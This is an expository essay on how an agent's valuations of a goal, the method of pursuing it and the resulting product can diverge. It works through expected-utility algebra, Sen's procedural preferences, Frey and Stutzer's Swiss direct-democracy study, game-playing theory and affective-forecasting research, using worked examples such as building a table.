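# How an Agent's Evaluations of a Goal, a Method and a Product Can Come Apart

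## Goal, method and product as three objects of evaluation

An agent that acts on purpose can evaluate the outcome it aims at, how it pursues that outcome, and what it ends up with. Everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish these. "I want to build a table" might express a wish for a table, a wish to spend some weekends in a workshop, or both. The ambiguity is usually harmless because the evaluations agree, but sometimes they differ. A student may want a degree, dread the coursework, and feel little when the certificate arrives. An amateur baker may love baking but give every cake away.

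The *goal* is the outcome as the agent describes it to itself before acting. The *method* is what the agent does to reach the goal, including the plan and the activity of carrying it out. The *product* is what actually results, including features that the goal description left out. The philosopher John Dewey similarly distinguished an end-in-view from an actual result. Goal and product differ even when the agent succeeds, because a goal is a description, usually a short one, and a product has far more features than any description mentions.

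Suppose Mara's goal is to have a sturdy kitchen table. Her two possible methods are building one by hand from oak boards and buying one from a shop. Whichever she picks, the product will be a particular table with a height, a colour, a smell of varnish and a history. Her goal doesn't specify whether her chairs will fit under the table.

This three-way division is the report's own, assembled from philosophy of action, economics, psychology, neuroscience and reward learning, which is the study of how to work out what someone values from what they do. Parts of it are very old. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that some ends are activities while others are products apart from the activities, as a ship is apart from shipbuilding. He added that where there is a separate product, it is by nature better than the activity. Mara may not share that ranking, because she might care more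 about the joinery than about the table. Aristotle could answer that the joinery was then her real end all along. That answer works if she has only one end, but she may well have both the joinery and the table as ends.

### Wanting, liking and approving

An agent can take several attitudes to each of these objects. *Wanting* something means being moved to pursue it. *Liking* something means finding it pleasant or satisfying when it is present. *Approving* of something means judging it good or acceptable on reflection. Mara may approve of making her own furniture but never want to do it. Wanting can also occur without liking, so she may want to make furniture every Saturday and still dislike the work all day.

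Liking and wanting work somewhat differently for a goal, a method and a product. Mara can like the sawing while she saws and the table once it stands in her kitchen. Before she acts, there is no table to like, so her liking cannot apply to the goal in the same sense. She can only enjoy the thought of a table or predict that she will like the real one. Wanting the goal means being motivated to bring it about, while wanting the finished table means being motivated to keep and use it.

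*The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, by Ortony, Clore and Collins, presents a psychological theory that divides everything people evaluate into events, actions and objects. People judge events by their goals, which are representations of desired states of the world, actions by standards, which are often but not necessarily moral, and objects by their tastes. In Mara's case, the event is her getting a table, the action is building or buying it, and the object is the table itself. The fit is close, although the division is a starting assumption of the theory and no experiment established it. The theory also pairs each kind of thing with only one kind of criterion, which is too simple here, since Mara can find the shop table handsome and still disapprove of it because of where the timber came from.

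The table below keeps to one attitude for each object: wanting for the goal, liking for the method and the product.

| Wants the goal? | Likes the method? | Likes the product? | A recognisable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Mara needs a table, enjoys building it and is fond of the result. |
| Yes | Yes | No | She enjoys every weekend of the building, and her chairs do not fit under the table. |
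| Yes | No | Yes | She hates the sawdust and the blisters, and loves the table. |
| Yes | No | No | She endures an afternoon in a furniture warehouse and regrets what she brought home. |
| No | Yes | Yes | She joins a woodworking class for the company and comes away with a table she keeps. |
| No | Yes | No | She enjoys the same class and leaves her table on the kerb. |
| No | No | Yes | Her sister nags her into buying one, she resents the errand, and a month later she would not part with it. |
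| No | No | No | Her sister nags her into it, and everything about it annoys her. |

In the lower four rows, she acts for a reason other than wanting a table, such as the company at the class or the sister. In any row, she may approve or disapprove. She may also be indifferent, but yes-or-no entries don't distinguish feeling nothing about a product from being unable to stand it.

### The one-number model

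Economists and decision theorists usually begin with something much simpler, a single number for each option. For a method m the number is

V(m) = Σₒ P(o | m) · u(o) − c(m)

Here P(o | m) is the probability that method m leads to outcome o. The *utility* u(o) is how good that outcome would be, and c(m) is the money, time and effort the method takes. The sum runs over all possible outcomes. The agent works out V for every available method and picks the method with the highest V.

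Suppose Mara values a sturdy table at 100 and a wobbly one at 20. If she builds the table, she has a 70 per cent chance of a sturdy one, and she counts the boards and the weekends of work as a loss of 30. Building is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 30 = 46. If she buys from the shop, she has a 95 per cent chance of a sturdy table, at a cost of 45. Buying is then worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 − 45 = 51, so she should buy, by a small margin.

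Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives a version without the cost term, in which an action is worth the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its consequences. The two versions agree if the cost is counted as one of those consequences. The essay also distinguishes utility, which belongs to outcomes, from *expected* utility, the weighted sum, which belongs to actions. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers. Mara's 46 for building therefore comes entirely from the tables that building might lead to, minus the cost. The formula does not count any enjoyment of the work itself.

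Her attitudes to goal, method and product reduce to this one number only under three assumptions:

1. The method has no worth of its own. It matters for what it produces and what it costs.
2. The agent predicts correctly how it will judge the product.
3. The goal description captures everything that matters about the product.

Each can fail, and each failure is one way for the evaluations to separate.

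If the first condition fails, an agent's evaluation of a method no longer follows from her evaluation of the goal. For example, if Mara enjoys joinery enough to add 10 to the value of building a table, building scores 56 and buying scores 51. She should then build, even though her opinion of tables and of the shop hasn't changed.

Failures of the second and third assumptions pull the product away from the goal, and from the outside they can look identical, since in both cases Mara gets the sturdy table she asked for and is disappointed. A small piece of algebra separates them. Let g be a table that fits her description and is otherwise unremarkable, and let o be the table she actually gets. Write u for her forecast and v for her judgement once she lives with the thing. Then

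v(o) − u(g) = [v(g) − u(g)] + [v(o) − v(g)]

The first bracket is her error about the features she considered, and the second is the effect of the features she left out. Suppose she forecast a value of 100. After living with a sturdy table, she finds that sturdiness matters less to her than she expected, and she would value a sturdy but otherwise unremarkable table at 80. This one is also too high for her chairs, which takes off another 30. She ends at 50, with 20 points of the shortfall due to a bad forecast and 30 due to an incomplete description. A month with a borrowed table would have corrected the forecast, but to anticipate the problem with the chairs she needed only a fuller description or a measurement of the table's height.

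Bad luck alone does not make Mara's evaluations diverge. If she builds a table, it turns out wobbly and she gives it a utility of 20, she has missed her goal, but the formula already included a 30 per cent chance of a wobbly table with that utility.

The one-number model can handle these cases if outcomes are described more fully. The outcome could be "a sturdy table of the right height that I made myself and enjoyed making", with a utility to match. The sum then works, but you can't tell from the total what went into it. Suppose two people both put building at 56, one because she loves woodwork and the other because she trusts her own joints more than the shop's. If each is offered a free finished oak table of guaranteed quality, the second will gladly take it, but the first may feel she is losing the weekends she would have spent building. Anyone who wants to predict what they will do,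 or to help them, needs to know the parts as well as the total.

### Terminal and instrumental value

An older distinction is between things an agent values for their own sake, which have *terminal* value, and things it values for what they lead to, which have *instrumental* value. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a man who wants to give his sister penicillin and wants to save her life. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would no longer want to give it to her, but he would still want to save her life. An agent's instrumental values change with its beliefs about what leads to what.

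The classic argument that some values must be terminal is a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates it by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that their needs be satisfied, but we can then ask why that is good. If each thing is good only because of the next, the chain has to end in something that is good in its own right. Aristotle gave a version of the same argument, and he also allowed that some things are valued both for themselves and for the sake of something else. He thought people choose honour and pleasure for the sake of happiness but would choose them even if nothing came of them.

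That last remark can also be used as a test. If Mara is told that someone will burn her table as soon as she finishes it, and she still wants to plane the boards, then the planing has some terminal value for her.

Goal, method and product are parts of a single course of action, while terminal and instrumental are ways of valuing any of those parts, so goals aren't always terminal and methods aren't always instrumental. Mara's goal is very likely instrumental, since she wants a table in order to have friends round to dinner. Her method may be partly terminal. The product can be either or both. She may buy a table to eat at and later want to keep it even if she never eats at home again.

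The test with the burning table can misclassify things that someone values as ends, as an argument by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she separates two contrasts that the tradition had merged. One is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. The other is between value that a thing has because of its own internal properties and value that it has because of its relations to other things. Given this distinction, someone can value a thing for its own sake *because* it is useful. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Mara might value a good hand plane in this way, but stop treasuring it if it no longer cut. Because the test removes the plane's usefulness, it would also remove her regard for the plane, and so wrongly class it as a mere means.

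Some philosophers reject terminal value. Dewey held that what is an end in one context is a means in another, and Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is derivative. The encyclopedia finds that Beardsley goes too far, because things could have value in their own right even if nobody could *know* that they do. Describing one person's attitudes doesn't require settling this dispute. Mara can treat the joinery as an end this month, and her choices will differ from those of someone who treats it as a chore.

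### Weber's two kinds of rational action

The sociologist Max Weber made a similar distinction, but he classified actions, whereas the philosophers classified values. An action is *instrumentally rational* (in German, *zweckrational*) when the agent uses its expectations about how things and people will behave to pursue ends it has weighed up. It is *value-rational* (*wertrational*) when the agent acts from a conscious belief that a way of behaving is worthwhile in itself, whether or not it succeeds. Mara is acting in an instrumentally rational way when she compares prices, failure rates and free weekends. Her action is value-rational if she builds the table because she believes that people ought to make the things they live with, and would build it even knowing that it will probably wobble.

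Weintraub (2005), in *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics*, stresses that Weber counted both instrumentally rational and value-rational action as rational, since in both the agent consciously and systematically fits action to explicit ends. In instrumentally rational action, the agent has many ends, weighs them against each other and considers unintended consequences. In value-rational action, the agent serves one absolute end, or very few, and refuses to compromise or weigh the downsides.

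That refusal makes value rationality harder to fit into the one-number model than ordinary enjoyment of a method. The model can represent Mara's pleasure in joinery by adding 10 to V(build), because a big enough discount at the shop would still change her mind. If she builds on principle, no discount will change her mind, so no finite number added to V(build) describes her correctly at every price. A rule that excludes "buy" before any comparison would describe her better. Knowing that a method has terminal value for an agent therefore does not settle whether the agent would trade it against other goods.

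### States, actions and rewards

The last set of terms comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn what to do from numerical rewards. The field describes behaviour as a series of steps, so its terms can be used to identify where the worth lies in a course of action.

A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, and an *action* is something it can do there. Suppose Mara has three possible states: an empty kitchen, a pile of cut boards, and a table in place. In the empty kitchen, she can order a table, which takes her straight to the third state, or saw boards, which takes her to the second. With the cut boards, she can assemble a table, which takes her to the third. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, such as "saw, then assemble". A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions she actually goes through.

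The *reward function* assigns each state or action a number for how good it is in itself. Suppose getting a table has a reward of 10, sawing −2, assembling −1 and ordering −4. The *value function* gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. The value of the empty kitchen is −2 − 1 + 10 = 7 if the agent builds a table and −4 + 10 = 6 if it orders one.

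The pile of cut boards shows why reward and value need separate names. The pile has no reward of its own, because Mara has no use for cut boards as such. Its value is −1 + 10 = 9, because one step of mildly tiresome work (−1) turns it into a table (+10). Reward corresponds roughly to terminal value, while the pile's 9 points are wholly instrumental. If Mara discovers that the boards have warped and will never hold together, the pile's value under the same policy drops to −1, but the reward function does not change.

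Because rewards can attach to actions, these terms can describe a method that is good in itself. If the reward for sawing changes from −2 to +1, the total for the building trajectory rises from 7 to 10, while the reward for reaching the state with the table stays at 10. An incomplete goal description is harder to spot in these terms. "A table in place" is a single state, so every table that could stand in the kitchen gets the same reward, including the one that is too high for the chairs. To give that table a lower reward, whoever defines the states must first split this state in two, which requires already knowing that height matters.

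## Valuing or rejecting a method for its own sake

The one-number model leaves out any value a method has in itself, which can be positive or negative. Mara enjoys joinery, for example, but she might turn down a free table because her cousin stole it.

### The most comfortable chair

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of outcome in "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997). A *culmination outcome* is only the final state, while a *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process that led to it, such as who made the choice and what else was available. In Sen's example, a guest at a garden party can easily see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host insisted that she sit in it, but if the choice is hers, she takes a less comfortable one.

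If a guest ends up in the best chair, the culmination outcome is the same whether she grabbed it or the host steered her to it. She welcomes the chair from the host but won't take it herself, so a ranking of who ends up in which chair can't describe her preferences. She wants the comfort and likes the chair, but she dislikes helping herself to it.

Manners like hers can also break a standard condition on consistent choice. Write C(B) for the option that a person picks from a menu B. *Contraction consistency*, which economists also call property α, requires that

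if x = C(B), and A is a smaller menu drawn from B that still contains x, then x = C(A).

In other words, removing options you weren't going to pick shouldn't change your pick. Suppose the garden has an armchair, a deckchair and a stool, in descending order of comfort, and the guest's rule is never to take the best seat on offer. She picks the deckchair when all three are there. If someone then carries the armchair indoors, the deckchair becomes the best seat, so she picks the stool. An economist who recorded only the seats would have to conclude that she prefers the deckchair to the stool and also the stool to the deckchair.

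Sen thought that such a guest was still maximising. She can have a stable ranking of comprehensive outcomes that puts "the deckchair, leaving a better seat for someone else" above the stool, and the stool above "the deckchair, leaving only worse seats". Her choices from both menus follow from that ranking.

Her reluctance might still be instrumental. Sen allowed that people sometimes hold back to protect their reputations, and a guest who does so is avoiding one consequence of taking the armchair, being thought greedy. If she would leave the armchair even when she arrived early and nobody would ever know which seats had been free, she objects to the act of taking it.

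### Having a say in Switzerland

It is hard to measure how much people care about a process, because good processes tend to have good results. Citizens with more say over their government may be happier because they enjoy having a say, or because they get better roads and lower taxes. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) tried to separate these two sources of happiness. They use *procedural utility* to mean the well-being people get from how things happen, in addition to what they get from the outcome. It can come from living under particular institutions, from activities that people enjoy or dislike in themselves, and from how other people treat them.

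Switzerland's 26 cantons, which are roughly its states, differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law, a constitutional change or a spending plan. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton from 1 to 6, with higher scores where citizens need fewer signatures, have longer to collect them, and can challenge smaller sums of spending. They combined the scores with a survey from 1992 to 1994, in which about 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale. The design relies on foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies as their Swiss neighbours but can't vote on them, so they should benefit from the results of votes but not from taking part.

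The average ratings were as follows:

| | Weak participation rights | Strong participation rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.176 | 8.402 | 0.226 |
| Foreigners | 7.625 | 7.602 | −0.023 |
| Gap between them | 0.551 | 0.800 | 0.249 |

Citizens, but not foreigners, were more satisfied where rights were stronger. Frey and Stutzer interpret the 0.249 by which the satisfaction gap between the two groups widens as procedural utility. But its standard error is 0.133, so it is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

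The estimate is about as uncertain in Frey and Stutzer's regression, which controls for age, health, income, employment, language region, urban living and membership of associations. The coefficient for one extra point of participation rights is 0.097 for citizens and 0.067 lower for foreigners, from which they infer that about two thirds of the benefit is procedural. The t-value for the difference between the two groups is −1.75, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is −2.37 in a version that includes voter turnout.

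They also compare the effect with that of income. Moving from Geneva, which has the weakest rights, to Basel-Landschaft, which has the strongest, raises a citizen's chance of reporting complete satisfaction by about 9.1 percentage points through procedural utility alone. Moving from the lowest income bracket to the highest raises it by 6.5 points. The comparison is less impressive if the second-highest bracket is used instead, since the same regression gives 9.3 points for it. The comparison also applies an imprecise estimate to the full range of the index.

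Frey and Stutzer's positive result concerns the right to vote, which is a feature of the situation in which a citizen acts. Voting itself is a method, something she does to get a policy she wants. They found no link between life satisfaction and average turnout over 45 national ballots, and no procedural benefit from living in a canton that held more ballots. As they point out, the null result for voting doesn't show that voters get nothing out of it. People who enjoy voting may vote while those who don't stay at home, leaving both groups equally content.

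The design depends on foreigners sharing fully in the results of cantonal politics. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge that national law tends to favour citizens, and they have to assume that cantons don't add discrimination of their own. They also need the foreigners in different cantons to be comparable. Geneva hosts many international organisations, and its foreign residents may have little in common with those of a rural canton.

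Language is the most serious confound. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used a different survey, the Swiss Household Panel, and found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction after controlling for language. *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?* (Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter, 2011) used data on 5,565 respondents from 2006 and found no substantial positive effect of direct democracy on happiness in any of its 12 models with cultural and economic controls. The two influences are hard to separate because German-speaking cantons have the strongest participation rights. In the 2011 study, the index of these rights has a correlation of 0.82 with linguistic culture.

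These later studies mainly test whether direct democracy makes residents happier overall, so they don't directly refute a result about the gap between citizens and foreigners. But language could affect that gap too. Frey and Stutzer's controls remove only the differences between language regions that citizens and foreigners share. If being a foreigner is harder in German-speaking cantons than in French-speaking ones, a difference their regression has no term for, the gap will be wider where rights are stronger, even if nobody cares about voting.

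Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter report a finding that fits poorly with the proposed mechanism. On their scale from 0 to 10, foreigners were 0.43 points less satisfied with life than comparable citizens, but 0.46 points more satisfied with how Swiss democracy works. If foreigners were unhappy because they could not vote, one might expect them to be less satisfied with the democracy that excludes them. The Swiss data are compatible with procedural utility but are only weak evidence for it.

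A choice can reveal more than a satisfaction score about whether someone values a method for its own sake. Frey and Stutzer mention people who would rather make a decision themselves than delegate it, even though they expect a worse result on average. These people value making the decision themselves enough to accept a worse expected result.

### When the goal serves the method

Games reverse the usual relation between goal and method, because players adopt the goal for the sake of the activity of pursuing it. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits analysed game-playing in terms of a goal, limits on the permitted means, and the players' acceptance of those limits. The goal can be described without mentioning the game. In golf, it is to have a ball in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. The players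 accept the rules because doing so makes the activity possible. A walker who goes the long way round because a landslide has blocked the road also uses inefficient means, but she isn't playing a game, since she would take the road if she could.

Sen's guest objects only to taking the armchair, so she would be delighted if someone else put her in it. A golfer would lose what she came for if someone else put her ball in the hole, because she came to play and has almost no use for a ball in a hole as such. If the outcome in the one-number model is "ball in the hole", carrying the ball there always ranks above playing golf, because it is quicker and more reliable.

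Some players do care a great deal about winning, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes them from other players in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). In *achievement play*, a person plays because she values winning, either for its own sake or for what it brings, such as prize money. In *striving play*, she temporarily takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. She tries as hard as anyone during the game but may not care afterwards who won. Outside the game, a striving player may look for an evenly matched opponent, or decline to read a strategy guide that would let her beat her usual partner every week. Both choices lower her chance of winning, so they would be strange if winning were her ultimate aim.

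Nguyen uses what he calls stupid games to argue that players can really want to win for the sake of the struggle, against the objection that they are only pretending. In a stupid game, failing is the fun part, but only if you are trying to succeed. In Twister, for example, players stretch into awkward positions on a mat and eventually fall over. The falling is funny, but someone who falls on purpose spoils it. The players therefore need a real desire to stay up, for the sake of an evening that goes best if they fail. The example shows that such desires are possible but not how common they are, since most games are also enjoyable to win.

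Harry Frankfurt made a related argument about life in general in "On the Usefulness of Final Ends", an essay from the early 1990s. Activity is usually thought to get its worth from the ends it serves. Frankfurt agreed that activity needs an end, but argued that final ends (ends with terminal value) also get some of their value from the activity they make possible. Someone with no final ends would have nothing to work towards, so nothing she did could be useful, and her life would be empty and boring. Having useful work to do is therefore valuable in itself, and final ends have instrumental value because, being final, they make such work possible.

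A person deciding what to live for should therefore consider both how good each end would be once she had achieved it and what pursuing it would involve. A splendid result she could get by pressing a button would give her very little to do, while a more modest one might give her decades of absorbing work.

Frankfurt's argument requires that an end stay final even when someone adopts it for the sake of the work, because the work is useful only if its result matters. If Mara treated the table as a pretext for planing boards, she would have no reason to care whether the joints fitted, and the planing would be much less absorbing. Games avoid this difficulty because they are short. A striving player can drop her goal when the evening is over, but someone who devotes thirty years to restoring a river can't easily regard the river as disposable.

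### Methods and their side effects

People often reject a method because of something it causes along the way. This objection is instrumental, but it is easy to mistake for an objection to the method itself. To tell the two apart, we need to know which events are part of an agent's plan and which merely accompany it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention in a way that can do this. In the definition's simplest form, an agent who does *a* intends to cause an outcome if some other action *a′* would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under *a′*. If your plants were certain to grow anyway, you wouldn't bother to water them, so when you water them you intend them to grow.

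An agent can have several reasons that are insufficient separately, so the fuller definition applies to a set of outcomes Y. It requires that

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with Y fixed as a would have made it),

where EU is expected utility as the agent sees it, and that no smaller set would pass the same test. The second requirement keeps irrelevant outcomes from slipping in alongside relevant ones.

One of their examples is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and, as a side effect, destroys Alice's car. He knew that the car would burn. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, the garage 40, and his regret about the car costs him 5. Burning the garage is then worth 100 − 40 − 5 = 55, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The test gives these results:

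- *The payout.* If Bob got the money without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100. That beats 55, so he intends to get the payout.
- *The car.* If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth −5. He would still prefer to burn it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.
- *The payout and the car together.* Guaranteeing both makes leaving the garage alone worth 95, which passes. But the payout passes without the car, so the car is surplus and the second requirement excludes it.
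- *The burning of the garage.* Suppose lightning were certain to burn it down, with the same payout and the same damage to the car. Doing nothing would then be worth 55, exactly as good as arson, so he intends the garage to burn.

Bob therefore intends to lose the garage as a step towards the money, even though he dislikes the loss itself, which costs him 40. The car burns just as predictably, but its burning doesn't help him get the money.

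Whether an agent intended an outcome depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues borrow a philosophers' example about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Some legal standards count almost certain side effects as indirectly intended, so Bob could still be held responsible for the car.

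Suppose two of Bob's neighbours refuse to try the same scheme, one out of concern for Alice's car and the other because it is fraud. If Alice moves her car to another street, the first may go ahead, but the second will still refuse. Only the objection to fraud is a rejection of the method for its own sake, and even the second neighbour may really be objecting to the risk of prison. Joseph Raz makes the general point in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005) that plans for reaching the same end have different advantages and disadvantages, so the reasons for following them differ in strength from one another and from the reasons for the end. A person can strongly favour one plan over another without valuing any of them for its own sake.

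The definition can also identify which of Mara's reasons concern the method. With 10 points for enjoyment, building was worth 56 to her and buying 51. If she could have the same enjoyment while buying from the shop, buying would rise to 61, so enjoyment is one of her reasons for building rather than buying. The lower cost of building is another. The table is not, because if the shop sold her exactly the table she would have built, with its 30 per cent chance of wobbling, buying would fall to 76 − 45 = 31. But what counts as a reason for a method depends on the alternative. Compared with doing nothing, the table is a reason to build, because doing nothing would be worth 76 if the table simply appeared in her kitchen.

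### Writing the method into the outcome

In that calculation, Mara's enjoyment was one of the outcomes of building. An objector can use this to argue that methods have no separate value. On this view, if you care how something happened, then how it happened is part of what happened, and a fuller description of the outcome will include it.

Mathematically, an expected-utility model can include the procedure in its description of the outcome, and Sen's comprehensive outcomes depend on this. Frey and Stutzer claim that the standard model can't accommodate preferences about procedures, but that is true only if outcomes exclude procedures. However, if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, the model makes no predictions.

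The garden party example shows how much is lost. The three seats give four menus with at least two options: all three seats together, and each of the three pairs. A guest could choose from these menus in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 different patterns. If she cares only about her strict ranking of the seats, 6 patterns are possible, so the theory rules out 18. If she also cares about whether a seat is the best on offer, 10 patterns are possible, including the polite guest's, and the theory still rules out 14. But if every seat counts as a different outcome on every menu, "the stool when the deckchair was the alternative" has nothing to do with "the stool when the armchair was the alternative". All 24 patterns are then possible, because whatever the guest chooses, there is some ranking that she could have been maximising.

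John Broome discusses this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but they aren't if staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. However, if we may always distinguish outcomes in this way, nobody's preferences can be circular, and the requirement that they not be circular rules nothing out.

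Broome's solution was to treat two outcomes as different only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may have a case if cowardice is worth avoiding, but he would have none if he distinguished between staying at home on the third and the fourth of the month for no reason. The rule restores the theory's content, but to apply it we need a view about which differences a person can reasonably care about. We must already have decided that cowardice, or taking the best chair, can matter, so the description of the outcome records an earlier evaluation of the method.

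Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can be less strict than Broome, since people do care about things for bad reasons. But she must still say in advance which features of a process matter and use the same features for the next choice. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge that procedural utility can be called tautological, and reply that economists often use ordinary prices and costs in an equally tautological way. They likewise conclude that a useful theory must specify when procedures will affect people's behaviour or well-being. They tried to do this by comparing citizens with foreigners, and the data could have contradicted them.

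The objection does rule out one simple version of separateness, in which a method's worth is a fixed amount added to the worth of its result. If Mara would be proud of a sturdy table she had built and embarrassed by a wobbly one, building adds value to the first and takes it away from the second, rather than adding the same 10 points to both. She still cares about the method, and we could measure how much by varying the method and keeping the table the same, but we would have to do this separately for each kind of table.

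### Dewey and the roast pig

John Dewey also opposed the separation, but on different grounds. The redescription objection treats methods as part of outcomes, whereas Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that nobody can properly judge an end apart from the means to it. He illustrated this with a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They touch the pigs, burn their fingers, lick them and like the taste. After that, whenever they want roast pork, they shut some pigs in a house and set fire to it.

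Dewey argued that if ends had value regardless of means, the villagers' method would not be absurd, since they wanted roast pork and got it. We see the absurdity only when we compare the pork with what they used up to get it, and with the other ways they could have cooked a pig. He concluded that weighing means is part of valuing ends, and that people who ignore the means have only idle wishes.

The story doesn't establish quite so much. Suppose a villager values roast pork at 10, a house at 500 and an afternoon at the oven at −1. Burning the house to cook the pork then totals −490, and using the oven totals 9. Burning the house is the worse choice even though the pork is worth 10 either way. The villagers' mistake was to leave out the house, and they could correct it without changing their opinion of pork. The story also doesn't involve a method that is bad in itself. Burning down a house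 is a bad way to cook because it destroys a house, and that loss counts like any other.

Dewey's view is more plausible when applied to the *adoption* of ends. Deciding to pursue something is different from thinking it would be good to have, and the decision does depend on the means. Stephen White argues in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning* that you shouldn't commit yourself to an achievement, however great, if you know of decisive reasons against doing what it requires. A villager without an oven may sensibly give up on roast pork. But this reasoning works only if she can evaluate the pork and the fire, then compare them. Dewey's conclusion about what she should pursue therefore relies on separate evaluations of the end and the means.

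Games support his view best. Getting a ball into a hole is worth almost nothing apart from the playing, so nobody can say what it is worth without knowing how the player has to do it. Roast pork, however, can be enjoyed regardless of how it was cooked. A villager whose house has burned down by accident can enjoy the pork roasted in the fire that evening and still wish that there had been no fire.

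## Wanting a goal and disliking the product

The villagers in Lamb's story wanted roast pork, got it and liked it. People also work hard for things they then dislike. Suppose Ines spends three years trying to become head of her department, succeeds, and is miserable in the job. She may have been wrong about herself, expecting to enjoy being in charge when she hates it. Or she may enjoy being in charge, as she expected, but never have considered that the head spends two nights a week in hotels. Or she may have known all along that she wouldn't enjoy the job, and still felt drawn to it whenever she walked past the head's office.

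The one-number model assumes that the agent's forecast is correct and that the description is complete, and either assumption can fail. The pull of the office is harder to describe with the model, because the model also assumes that an agent pursues whatever it expects to value most. In that version of the story, Ines expected little from the job and pursued it anyway.

### Four kinds of utility

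The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the decision theorists Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin argued in "Back to Bentham?" (1997) that the word "utility" covers several different quantities. Jeremy Bentham had used it for pleasure and the absence of pain, while later economists mostly used it for whatever numbers best explain a person's choices. Berridge and Aldridge (2009), in *Decision Utility, Incentive Salience, and Cue-Triggered “Wanting”*, use a version with four kinds to analyse cravings:

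- *Predicted utility* is how much a person expects to like an outcome.
- *Decision utility* is the weight the outcome has in her decision, which an observer can infer from what she chooses and how hard she works for it.
- *Experienced utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is while she has it.
- *Remembered utility* is how pleasant or unpleasant she later takes it to have been.

Predicted and decision utility attach to the goal, since Ines has only a description of the job to judge and pursue before she gets it. Experienced utility attaches to the product, including the hotels. Remembered utility also concerns the product, but it can differ a good deal from what the person felt at the time. In an experiment that Kahneman and other colleagues published in 1993, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in the same cold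 water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. Most people said they would rather repeat the longer trial. Its experienced utility was lower because it added more pain to that of the short trial, but it ended less painfully and left a better memory.

None of the four covers approval. Ines may find the job unpleasant every day and still judge, on reflection, that it was worth taking because she protected her colleagues from a bad reorganisation. The discussion below is mostly about liking, because the psychologists and neuroscientists measured liking.

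The four utilities make it possible to extend the algebra used earlier for Mara's table. As before, let u be the forecast, v the judgement once the person has the thing, g something that fits the goal description and is otherwise unremarkable, and o the actual product. Write D(g) for decision utility. Then

D(g) − v(o) = [D(g) − u(g)] + [u(g) − v(g)] + [v(g) − v(o)]

The brackets show, in order, how far the wanting exceeds the forecast, the error in the forecast, and the harm done by features the description left out. Suppose Ines works for the headship as hard as she usually works for things she values at 90, although she expects to value it at only 70. An ordinary headship turns out to be worth 50 to her, and the hotels reduce that to 20. The shortfall of 70 consists of 20 points from excess wanting, 20 from the forecasting error and 30 from the omitted features.

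An observer who sees only Ines's effort and her disappointment knows the 90 and the 20. To find the 70, somebody has to ask her for her forecast before she gets the job. To find the 50, she would have to try a headship without the travel, perhaps by standing in for a month. The division also assumes that effort and forecasts can be measured on one scale, which is reasonable only if she usually works about as hard as her forecasts warrant.

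### Forecasting life with and without tenure

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings *affective forecasting*. One of the best-known studies of it concerns a goal much like Ines's. In "Immune Neglect" (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues surveyed academics at an American university about tenure, the permanent position that assistant professors either win or are refused after several years. Assistant professors still waiting for a decision predicted how happy they would be in general in the years after winning tenure and in the years after being refused it. Gilbert and colleagues compared these predictions with the happiness of former assistant professors who had already had their decision.

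Those still waiting for a tenure decision expected it to greatly affect their happiness for the first five years, and to have little effect after that. But among those who already had a decision, people who had won tenure were not reliably happier than people who had been refused it, even in the first five years. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people fail to foresee how well they will cope. Someone refused tenure finds reasons to think that the committee was biased, that the new job is more interesting, or that academic life was never for her. They call these processes the *psychological immune system*, and the paper's title refers to people's neglect of it when they predict how they will feel.

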